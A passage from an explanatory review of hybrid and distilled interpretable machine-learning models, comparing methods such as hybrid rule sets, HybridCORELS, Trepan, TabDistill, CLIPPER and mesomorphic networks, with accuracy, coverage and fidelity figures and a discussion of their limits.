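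Schwartz and colleagues constructed datasets where this difference approaches 25 percentage points, but it is usually much smaller in practice. On 13 real datasets, choosing the best leaves for each limit raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Choosing the best leaves is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Such problems are hard to solve in general, but a readable tree has few enough leaves that standard software can solve them exactly.

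### Rule sets and linear models

Wang's hybrid rule sets have one group of rules for the positive class and another for the negative class. An example for heart disease predicts disease in patients under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178, and in those who meet a second rule based on cholesterol and two other measurements. Of the remaining patients, it predicts no disease for those over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4. The black box decides the rest. Training minimises

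error + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × coverage

where the developer chooses θ₁ and θ₂. The program starts without any rules, so that the black box decides everything, and then adds or removes one rule at a time. It sometimes accepts a change that makes the objective worse, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less and less often.

The program needs the black box's predictions but no information about how it works, so a company could build rules around a product whose vendor keeps the details secret. The rules also use few features, which can save money when the features are medical tests.

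*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the idea to linear models with two thresholds. The linear model predicts the positive class for scores above the upper threshold and the negative class for scores below the lower one, and the black box classifies the cases in between. For example, the lender's logistic regression gave an applicant with three late payments and an income of 40 thousand a score of −0.1. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the black box would classify this applicant. An applicant with the same income and no late payments scores −2.8, so the linear model would predict repayment.

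To encourage coverage, the training objective penalises the distance between the thresholds. This makes the problem much easier to solve. On census data, training took about one minute for a hybrid linear model and eleven for a hybrid rule set.

Wang and Lin measured the trade-off on several datasets. These are some of the hybrids they presented for predicting high income from census data and delinquency from a survey of young people:

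| Task and hybrid | Accuracy of the black box alone | Accuracy of the hybrid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, two rules | 85.6% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Income, linear model | 85.6% | 86.1% | 39.0% |
| Delinquency, two rules | 90.4% | 90.6% | 80.0% |
| Delinquency, linear model | 90.3% | 90.6% | 85.5% |

A couple of short rules can replace a black box for most cases with little or no loss of accuracy. The small gains over the black box may well be noise, since 0.2 points on the delinquency data is about two people in a test set of roughly 800.

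On the income data, a fully transparent decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0% accuracy, with 100% coverage. The hybrid is no more accurate than this tree, but its readable part is shorter.

On two other datasets, accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose. In predicting whether drivers accept a coupon, the best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best transparent model 67.8%. In predicting whether police officers frisk someone they have stopped, the figures were 70.2% and 67.9%. A hybrid can increase coverage with little loss of accuracy only where a simple rule works well for a large group of cases.

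### Companion rule lists

A hybrid rule set fixes during training which model decides each case. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) instead describes a companion rule list, which lets the user choose between the rule's prediction and the black box's for any case that a rule covers. The list puts the most accurate rules first.

One list therefore contains several hybrids, depending on how many of its rules the user applies. In Pan and colleagues' example for credit decisions, the first rule covers 40% of customers and lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The first two rules together cover 70% and lower it by 0.3 points. The whole list covers everyone but lowers it by 2.8 points.

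Since the developer doesn't know which coverage users will want, training maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, minus a penalty for each rule. If T_m is the coverage of the first m rules and A_m the accuracy of the hybrid that uses them, the area is

½ × Σ (A_m + A_{m−1}) × (T_m − T_{m−1})

In the credit example, this is 0.58 points below the black box's accuracy. More than three quarters of that loss comes from the last 30% of customers.

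Pan and colleagues report better trade-offs from this method than from attaching a standard rule list to a black box after training. But letting users choose undermines the sufficiency of the explanations. Two loan officers could treat identical applicants differently if one followed the rule and the other followed the black box. An officer who disliked the rule's prediction could also use the black box's instead.

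### HybridCORELS

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found that repeated runs of these methods with the same settings can produce very different coverage, because the training programs search partly at random. On census data, the coverage of hybrid rule sets jumped from zero to about 50% at a certain penalty. A user who wanted companion rules to cover at least half of the cases in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, had to accept about 75% coverage in half of the runs.

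Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the developer set a minimum coverage. It adapts CORELS, a program that finds a provably optimal rule list by ruling out whole groups of lists that cannot beat the best one found so far. The list is optimal on the training data, among lists built from a fixed set of candidate rules (230 to 300 in these experiments).

There are two versions of HybridCORELS, which differ in the order of training:

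- If the developer trains the black box before the rules, the program knows which training cases the black box gets wrong and can choose rules that correct some of those mistakes. This also works with a black box that a company already uses.
- If the developer trains the rules first, the program assumes that the black box will get every remaining case right, apart from cases with identical features but different labels. The black box can then specialise in the cases that the rules leave over.

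For this specialisation, the black box still trains on all the data, but each case that the rules do not cover gets e^α times the weight of a covered one. With α = 1, a mistake on an uncovered case counts about 2.7 times as much, and with α = 2 about 7.4 times. In experiments with one type of black box, α = 2 improved its test accuracy on the uncovered cases 93% of the time. The largest improvement was 2.3 points. When coverage is very high, too much specialisation can make the black box overfit the few uncovered cases.

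Ferry and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, census income data and a dataset of about 203,000 Texans used to predict who has a job. On the income and employment data, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the black box alone. The table shows the hybrids they presented for employment, all using the same type of black box.

| Method | Rules | Accuracy | Coverage |
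|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.7% | 73.0% |

The researchers selected these examples for their accuracy on the test data, so the figures are slightly optimistic. The last three hybrids are about equally good and use similar rules, such as one that predicts employment for a head of household without a disability. HybridCORELS differs little in accuracy from companion rules in this example, so its main benefit is control over coverage.

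### Can a hybrid beat the black box alone?

A hybrid is more accurate than its black box if the transparent part makes fewer mistakes than the black box would on the cases the transparent part decides. In the four-leaf example, suppose the black box made 32 mistakes in leaf A instead of 16. It would then make 91 mistakes by itself, while the hybrid would still make 85.

Ferry and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. If a square map is divided into 36 cells, each with a positive or negative label, a complex model can choose every label separately, which allows 2³⁶ maps, or about 69 billion. A hybrid could instead group the 16 cells in the middle into four blocks and assign one label to each block. It then needs only 20 + 4 labels, which allows 2²⁴ maps, or about 17 million. Having fewer candidates lowers the hybrid's estimation error, and if the cells within each block really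 do share a label, the hybrid can still represent the correct map.

Their theorem limits the probability that a hybrid makes no mistakes on M training cases but has an error rate above ε on new ones. Let K be the number of possible complex models, S the number of simple ones and c the coverage. The two main terms of the limit are

K × (c + (1 − c)e^(−ε))^M + S × (1 − c + c·e^(−ε))^M

The first term grows with coverage, because the complex model gets fewer training cases. The second shrinks, because the simple model gets more. For the map, K is 2³⁶ and S is 2⁴ = 16. With 500 training cases and ε = 0.1, the limit is

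- 13% at a coverage of 10%
- less than 0.01% at a coverage of 30%
- above 100%, and so meaningless, at a coverage of 50%

Ferry and colleagues call the best intermediate coverage a "sweet spot". It is higher when there is more training data and lower when the black box is more complex.

The theorem depends on strong conditions. At least one hybrid must classify every case perfectly, and the figures above also assume that the developer already knows which region to give to the simple model. If the developer doesn't know this, the limits for all possible regions must be added together.

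Ferry and colleagues call their bound loose because the proof repeatedly adds up the failure probabilities of different models, as if no two of them could fail on the same sample. They warn against using the exact location of the sweet spot to guide real projects. The bound also exceeds 100% when coverage is zero, so it cannot be used to compare a hybrid with a black box alone.

A standard formula, the number of models × e^(−εM), does allow this comparison for the map. It gives about 10⁻¹¹ for the complex model alone, far below the theorem's best value for a hybrid, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the 17 million hybrids. So the intuition that a good hybrid has less room to overfit holds in this example, but the theorem is too loose to show it.

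The experimental evidence is limited too. When Ferry and colleagues trained the rules first, accuracy on COMPAS consistently peaked at an intermediate coverage. One of these hybrids used three rules based on age and earlier crimes to cover 42.7% of people, and its accuracy of 68.1% was higher than the black box's. On the other two datasets, the hybrids mostly only matched the black box. Wang and Lin also saw a small gain when predicting the financial success of films from reviews, but their test set contained only 124 films.

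### Partially interpretable trees

Frost and colleagues use a decision list, another name for a rule list, as the transparent part, and the black box decides any case that no rule covers. In November 2026, Schwartz and colleagues extended this approach to decision trees, which can defer individual leaves as in the lender's example. They compared three training algorithms:

- *PI-Branches* searches for the tree with the lowest total of error, penalty for deferred cases and penalty for each leaf.
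- *CART-and-convert* grows an ordinary tree greedily, without considering the black box, and afterwards decides which leaves to defer.
- *PI-CART* also grows the tree greedily, but chooses each split with the option to defer in mind.

The researchers scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Averaged over 15 datasets, the methods' scores ranged from 84.8% to 85.4%. The methods differed by up to 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently best. The averages exclude the two largest datasets, on which PI-Branches ran out of memory, and three artificial puzzles on which greedy splitting is known to fail.

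The cost of coverage differed much more between datasets than between methods. The table shows some of the results for CART-and-convert.

| Data | Black box alone | Hybrid with lower coverage | Hybrid with higher coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 94.7% | 90.9% (coverage 54%) | 83.0% (coverage 80%) |
| Breast tumours | 95.9% | 96.5% (coverage 49%) | 95.9% (coverage 88%) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 95.5% (coverage 52%) | 95.1% (coverage 84%) |
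| German credit | 74.7% | 75.7% (coverage 46%) | 73.7% (coverage 100%) |

For spam, part of the accuracy loss arises because the trees used only whether each numeric feature was above or below its median, while the black box used the exact values. For German credit, the hybrid with 46% coverage was more accurate than either the black box or the tree alone, but it classified only three more of the 300 people in the test set correctly than the black box did.

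Schwartz and colleagues expected CART-and-convert to be no more than a simple baseline, and they proved a theorem that helps explain its success. Let R̂ be the error rate of the tree before it defers anything, and R* that of the best tree of the same kind. At any level of coverage, the error of the converted tree exceeds that of the best possible hybrid tree by at most

R̂(1 − 2R*) + δ + α ≤ ⅛(1 + 2ε)² + δ + α

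Here ε = R̂ − R* is how far the original tree falls short of the best one, δ is how far the choice of deferred leaves falls short of the best choice, and α measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread over the data. If all three are zero, the limit is 1/8, or 12.5 points. The theorem covers only two-class problems and compares the best trade-offs that the penalty form can reach.

The limit is much larger than the differences the team measured, and is often too weak to be useful. In the lender's example, if the tree is the best of its kind, the first term is 0.15 × 0.7 = 10.5 points. The hybrid's total error is only 8.5%, so the theorem doesn't rule out even a hybrid that makes no errors at the same coverage.

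According to the theorem, a smarter method could help when the black box is much better for some groups than for others. Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one yes-or-no feature determines whether the black box is always right or guesses. This feature contains no information about the label, so the usual criterion for growing a tree does not favor splitting on it. PI-Branches and PI-CART did split on it, deferred to the black box where it was reliable, and clearly outperformed CART-and-convert. This could also happen with a black box trained on patients from one hospital and used in two, although the team has not found it in real data.

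Schwartz and colleagues also compared trees with Frost and colleagues' decision lists at equal coverage on 13 datasets, and found no reliable difference. On the four largest datasets, no difference exceeded 0.4 points. An earlier comparison by Frost and colleagues had favoured lists, but it used only one model per method, and the models differed in coverage.

In their last experiment, Schwartz and colleagues combined a tree with a concept bottleneck model. Many such models use a small neural network to predict the class from the concepts, which makes that step hard to interpret. For the CUB photos of 200 bird species, they replaced this network, which has about 60,000 parameters, with a tree that applies at most eight tests to the 112 concepts for each photo. If the tree defers, an unrestricted image classifier predicts the species.

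This hybrid matched the accuracy of the original concept bottleneck model with the tree deciding 57% of the photos. The unrestricted classifier decided the other 43%, so the match depends partly on that classifier. The tree identified a green kingfisher by itself, for example, but deferred a photo of a belted kingfisher after seven questions about features such as the colour of its back. The tree's answers also depend on the accuracy of the concepts, which another neural network estimates from the pixels. A reader can check how the tree got from "grey back" to its answer, but not why the network classified the back as grey.

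### What coverage does not measure

Coverage measures how many cases readable rules decide, whether or not anyone understands why the rules work. In Wang and Lin's hybrid for Yelp reviews of doctors, the rules cover 64.9% of reviews. One rule labels a review useful if it contains "age" and does not contain "worth". Anyone can apply the rules, but few people could say why they should work. The hybrid's accuracy is only 60.5% on data where about half of the reviews are useful.

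The size of the transparent part also matters. A tree with eight levels of questions can have 256 leaves, and an auditor who wants to know which birds it defers may have to read every path. If such a tree and a single rule each cover 57% of cases, they get the same coverage score, even though the rule is far easier to understand. Most training objectives penalize size separately, but size is only a proxy for how hard a model is to understand. Rule lists can also be hard to understand, because the fifth rule applies only to people whom the first four do not cover.

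A more serious objection is that hybrids tend to explain only the easy cases. In the lender's example, the black box is wrong for 35 of the 300 deferred applicants, or about 12%, compared with 40 of the other 700, or about 6%. The applicants most likely to get a wrong decision therefore get no explanation. Wang's comparison with a hospital fails here, because an experienced doctor can usually explain a difficult diagnosis and a black box cannot.

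The transparent part may also explain only one kind of outcome. Both rules in Wang and Lin's hybrid for the income data predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A lender might accept such a hybrid if the rules explained every refusal, but not if they explained only approvals. Total coverage can be the same in both cases, so a developer should report coverage separately for each outcome and each group of people.

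Wang and Lin suggest adding post hoc explanations for the cases the transparent model doesn't handle, but such explanations can misrepresent the black box. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the black box's decisions. The committee would have fewer cases to check if the transparent model handled more of them.

It is also unclear how often a hybrid is better than a strong transparent model. Wang and Lin, Ferry and colleagues, and Schwartz and colleagues did not compare their hybrids with explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which come close to boosted trees on many classification datasets and are transparent for every case. A hybrid's rules give shorter explanations than an EBM's curves, so the better choice may depend on whether readers need a brief reason for most decisions or a complete account of all of them.

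Human evidence on these questions is scarce. Pan and colleagues studied when 154 people with various backgrounds would switch from a black box to a companion rule, and how much accuracy they would give up to do so. The study measured preferences and did not test whether people understand a hybrid or make better decisions with it. Wang and Lin, Ferry and colleagues, and Schwartz and colleagues used only computed measures.

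Researchers could fill part of this gap with a forward-simulation test, in which participants say whether the transparent part decides a given case and, if so, what it predicts. They could also test whether people who see clear reasons for most of a hybrid's decisions start to trust the unexplained ones too, a risk specific to hybrids.

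## Can a black box help train a better transparent model?

A hybrid model still needs its black box for the cases its rules don't cover. Developers can avoid this by using a black box only during training, so that a transparent model makes every prediction. The black box may help if the transparent model is less accurate because it had too little data or its algorithm searched badly, but not if the transparent model cannot represent the pattern, as when a GAM is applied to the exclusive-or problem.

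### Distillation and Trepan

In distillation, a black box labels a set of inputs, and a transparent model learns from those labels instead of the true outcomes. The inputs can be artificial, so there is no limit to the number of examples. Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, add that the black box may remove some of the errors in the original labels. The transparent model is often a tree, but it can also be a GAM with curves fitted to the black box's scores.

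In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, a program that approximates a neural network with a decision tree:

1. The network labels all the training cases.
2. Trepan finds the leaf where another question could do most to improve agreement with the network. It multiplies the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree.
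3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach that leaf, Trepan generates artificial ones that meet every condition on the path, and the network labels them.
4. Trepan adds the question that best separates the network's labels, then returns to step 2. It stops at 15 questions, or earlier if every leaf almost certainly contains a single class.

The third step gives Trepan its main advantage. One of the datasets covers only 303 heart patients, so after four even splits an ordinary algorithm must choose the next question using fewer than 20 patients. But Trepan draws each feature of its artificial patients separately, so it can combine values that never occur together, and the network's labels for such patients may be meaningless.

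The table compares Trepan with C4.5, a standard greedy program trained on the true labels. The "gap closed" is Trepan's gain over C4.5 as a share of the network's gain over C4.5.

| Data | Network | C4.5 tree | Trepan tree | Gap closed | Trepan's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 80% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 52% | 85.7% |
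| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 29% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 53% | 95.9% |

The gain over C4.5 was significant on every dataset except promoters. Trepan's trees also had fewer questions, with 10 instead of 155 for protein-coding DNA. However, one question can combine several conditions, as in "are at least two of these three true?" On the other three datasets, Trepan's trees had more conditions in total than C4.5's. These richer questions do not explain the gain in accuracy, because a program that used them without a network was less accurate than Trepan on every dataset. The finished tree makes predictions without the network.

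### Fidelity is not accuracy

In distillation, fidelity is the share of cases on which the transparent model agrees with the black box, while accuracy is the share on which it agrees with the true labels. Suppose a black box correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 loan applicants, and a lender distils it into two decision trees.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees where the black box is right | 50 | 40 |
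| Disagrees where the black box is wrong | 0 | 60 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 92% |

With two classes, whenever the tree and the black box disagree, exactly one of them is right. Tree A copies all of the black box's mistakes and adds 50 of its own. Tree B corrects 60 of the mistakes and adds 40, so it has lower fidelity than tree A but is more accurate than the black box. A lender who wants to replace the black box should choose tree B. If the black box stays in use and the tree only has to describe it, tree A is better.

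Trepan's promoter tree had lower fidelity to the network than accuracy. The published percentages imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all cases, while the tree was wrong and the network right on about 8.7%.

Studies disagree about whether a model improves when it imitates the black box more closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that gains from distillation rose with fidelity, although perfect fidelity was neither reached nor necessary. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two in language models. Both studies trained neural networks to imitate the black box, so the results may not apply to trees.

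### Foundation models as teachers

*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) uses tabular foundation models as the black box and reports that the result depends strongly on which model learns from their labels. LightGBM kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the foundation model's AUC, but it is also a black box, so this is weak evidence of how much a readable tree would keep.

*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) skips the labelling step. It trains a neural network on many artificial tables to take a training set and output a complete decision tree with up to five questions per path. During training, the network is adjusted so that its trees predict the labels well. For a new task, the network produces a tree in a single pass, and the tree then makes predictions without the network.

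With 100 training cases, these trees had an average AUC 0.069 higher on one benchmark and 0.077 higher on another than trees of the same form trained from scratch with a gradient-based method. That is a large gain, but over only one way of training trees. Wang and Johansson describe their method as competitive with the full set of alternatives, including greedy trees, optimal trees and trees distilled from a foundation model. They compared only single trees, so their results do not show how much of the gap to a black box the method closes.

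### Labelling the unlabelled cases

A lender may know how 100 loans turned out while another 900 are still running. In grey-box self-training, a black box learns from the 100 known outcomes and predicts the other 900, and a transparent model then learns from all 1,000. If the black box is right 85% of the time, about 135 of the predicted outcomes are wrong. The method therefore improves the transparent model only if the additional cases help more than the wrong predictions hurt. Once trained, the transparent model makes predictions without the black box.

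Grau, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable semi-supervised classifier using two different strategies for amended self-labeling*, tested this on 55 datasets after hiding most of the labels. A random forest worked best as the black box. The table shows results for one type of rule list, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement with the true labels and 1 means perfect agreement.

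| Share of training cases with labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa of the rule list | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Best kappa among four other self-labelling methods | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Number of rules, relative to a list trained only on the labelled cases | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In this comparison, the transparent model was at least as accurate as the four other methods, which produce models that are hard to read. Its lead was largest when labels were scarce, but it then needed twice as many rules as a list trained only on the labelled cases. The researchers kept the lists shorter by giving less weight to doubtful labels, such as those that conflict with the labels of very similar cases. Without this weighting, the lists had three times as many rules when 10% of the data was labelled, and kappa was the same.

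This comparison does not show how much the rule list gained from the black box. Pintelas and colleagues came closer to measuring that, on six datasets about school results, finance and breast cancer. Their black box adds only its most confident predictions to the training data, learns from the larger set and repeats. They compared a transparent model trained on the final enlarged set with one that had labelled the extra cases itself. Using the black box's labels worked better in most comparisons when 10% to 30% of the data was labelled, but made little difference at 40% or 50%.

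Of the six datasets, the transparent model was clearly less accurate than the black box on the two from schools, more accurate on credit-card applications and about equal on the other three. Pintelas and colleagues warn that the method can fail if there are too few labels to train a good black box. One of the cancer datasets has only 116 patients, so when 10% of the data is labelled, the black box starts with about ten labelled patients. The labels it produced for that dataset hardly helped the transparent model.

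### Choosing the interactions for a GAM

A developer can also use a black box to choose which features to combine in a transparent model, and still train that model on the true outcomes. The locally additive models described earlier find their conditions this way. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the foundation model TabPFN to choose interaction terms for an EBM. For each case, a program called TabDistill hides different combinations of features, measures how TabPFN's prediction changes, and identifies which groups of features have a joint effect. The groups it identifies most often across cases become terms in the EBM, which makes its predictions without TabPFN.

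Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST, the EBM software's usual way of choosing pairs, on 44 classification datasets. They ranked nine selection methods, seven of them versions of TabDistill, with lower ranks being better.

| Number of interaction terms | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDistill, average rank by AUC | 2.80 | 3.25 | 4.11 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| FAST, average rank by AUC | 4.05 | 4.66 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 3.77 |

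TabDistill's lead in AUC mostly disappears with five or more terms, although it stays ahead on accuracy. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs, which means an EBM with many terms probably includes most of the important pairs however the developer picks them. The choice of pairs could matter more with 100 features and 4,950 pairs, but the study did not test that.

Ranks also don't measure the size of the gain, so they can't show what share of the accuracy gap TabDistill closed. Some gap evidently remains, because in a comparison of six models on regression datasets, the EBM with TabDistill's terms had an average rank of 2.37 by squared error, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30.

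Some of the gain may come from making the model harder to read, because TabDistill can choose groups of three features, while FAST is limited to pairs. In a model of used-car prices, TabDistill combined longitude, latitude and the type of car. A single heat map cannot show this term, so a reader needs a separate map for each type of car.

### Language models that write rules and features

A language model can supply information that a small table does not contain, for example that "awful" and "dreadful" mean nearly the same. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) uses this information to improve text classifiers. In its decision tree, a language model can expand a question about one word to cover related words. In its GAM, the language model's numerical representations of words and phrases help set the weights. The finished classifiers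 do not need the language model, and often run over 1,000 times faster than it does or in a thousandth of the memory.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write the rules themselves. Their method, CLIPPER, adapts an older program, SLIPPER, that builds a set of weighted rules through boosting. In each round, the language model sees up to 100 labelled cases, mostly ones that the existing rules handle badly, and writes one new rule as a short piece of code. The software then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it the weight

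½ × ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where p and q are the shares of the current case weights that belong to positive and negative cases matching the rule, and ε is a tiny constant. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.10, the rule's weight is about 0.55. To classify a new case, the software adds the weights of all matching rules to a constant and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. No language model takes part in this step.

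The study compares CLIPPER with SLIPPER, the same transparent model trained alone. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the two methods differ only in what writes the rules. With 1,200 training cases, and with both methods limited to samples of 100 per round, the average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. But SLIPPER does not normally have this limit, and when it could search all the training data, CLIPPER was better only up to about 500 training cases.

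Kumar and colleagues then gave the language model a list of the best single condition for each feature, which SLIPPER's search had found in the full data. With these hints, CLIPPER had lower error than SLIPPER at eight of nine training sizes and higher error only at 2,000 cases. The advantage seems to come from background knowledge, which matters less as data accumulate. The advantage was much larger on text, where the language model could write patterns that SLIPPER cannot search for. These comparisons are with other readable models, so they do not measure how much of the gap to a black box was closed. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) similarly reports that a language model improves decision trees when only a few labelled cases are available.

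Some methods of this kind still need the language model after training. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), a language model writes yes-or-no questions about each case and answers them, and a logistic regression weighs the answers. Revising the questions over several rounds raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points compared with writing them in one go. The language model must still answer the questions for every new case. As in a concept bottleneck model, a reader can see how much each answer counted but not why the language model gave it.

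### A separate linear model for each case

Mesomorphic networks also keep the black box. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (2024), train a neural network that reads a case and writes a linear model for that case alone:

s(x) = w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x) × xⱼ

Unlike logistic regression, a mesomorphic network can represent interactions between features. For example, a late payment may add 0.9 to one applicant's score and 0.2 to another's. On 35 classification datasets, mesomorphic networks ranked significantly higher by AUC than logistic regression and decision trees. CatBoost and an ordinary network of the same design had better average ranks, but the differences were not significant. These results suggest that mesomorphic networks close most of the gap between transparent models and black boxes.

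But the weights can be misleading. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true outcome is x₁ + 3x₂. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the outcome is 14. The network can reach 14 with the true weights, 1 and 3, but also with 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 = 14. A reader who saw the second pair would conclude that x₂ has no effect, even though raising x₂ by 1 would raise the outcome by 3.

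Hammer and colleagues argue that the original training method encourages such solutions because it penalises the total size of the weights. Their example does not quite show this, since 7 and 0 have a larger total than 1 and 3. But the weights 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and their total is 3.5 rather than 4, so the penalty does favour a wrong explanation. In an experiment where the true effects for one case were known to be 0.67 and 0.90, the original method gave weights of about −0.005 and 0.009, although its predictions were nearly as accurate as the noise allowed.

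Their remedy is a second training penalty that requires the weights for one case to also predict the network's output for similar cases. In the same experiment, this produced weights of 0.66 and 0.91 with almost no change in error.

Even with reliable weights, a mesomorphic network is not a transparent model. Anyone can check the final sum, but finding the next applicant's weights requires running the network, and an auditor cannot read the rule that produces them. The result is closer to a LIME explanation that always adds up exactly to the prediction.

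The accuracy advantage is also less certain than the first study suggests. On seven datasets that Hammer and colleagues chose because standard methods do relatively poorly on them, the average AUC was 0.829 for CatBoost, 0.808 for the original mesomorphic network and 0.818 for the corrected one. Logistic regression, which doesn't need a network to generate its weights, averaged 0.820.
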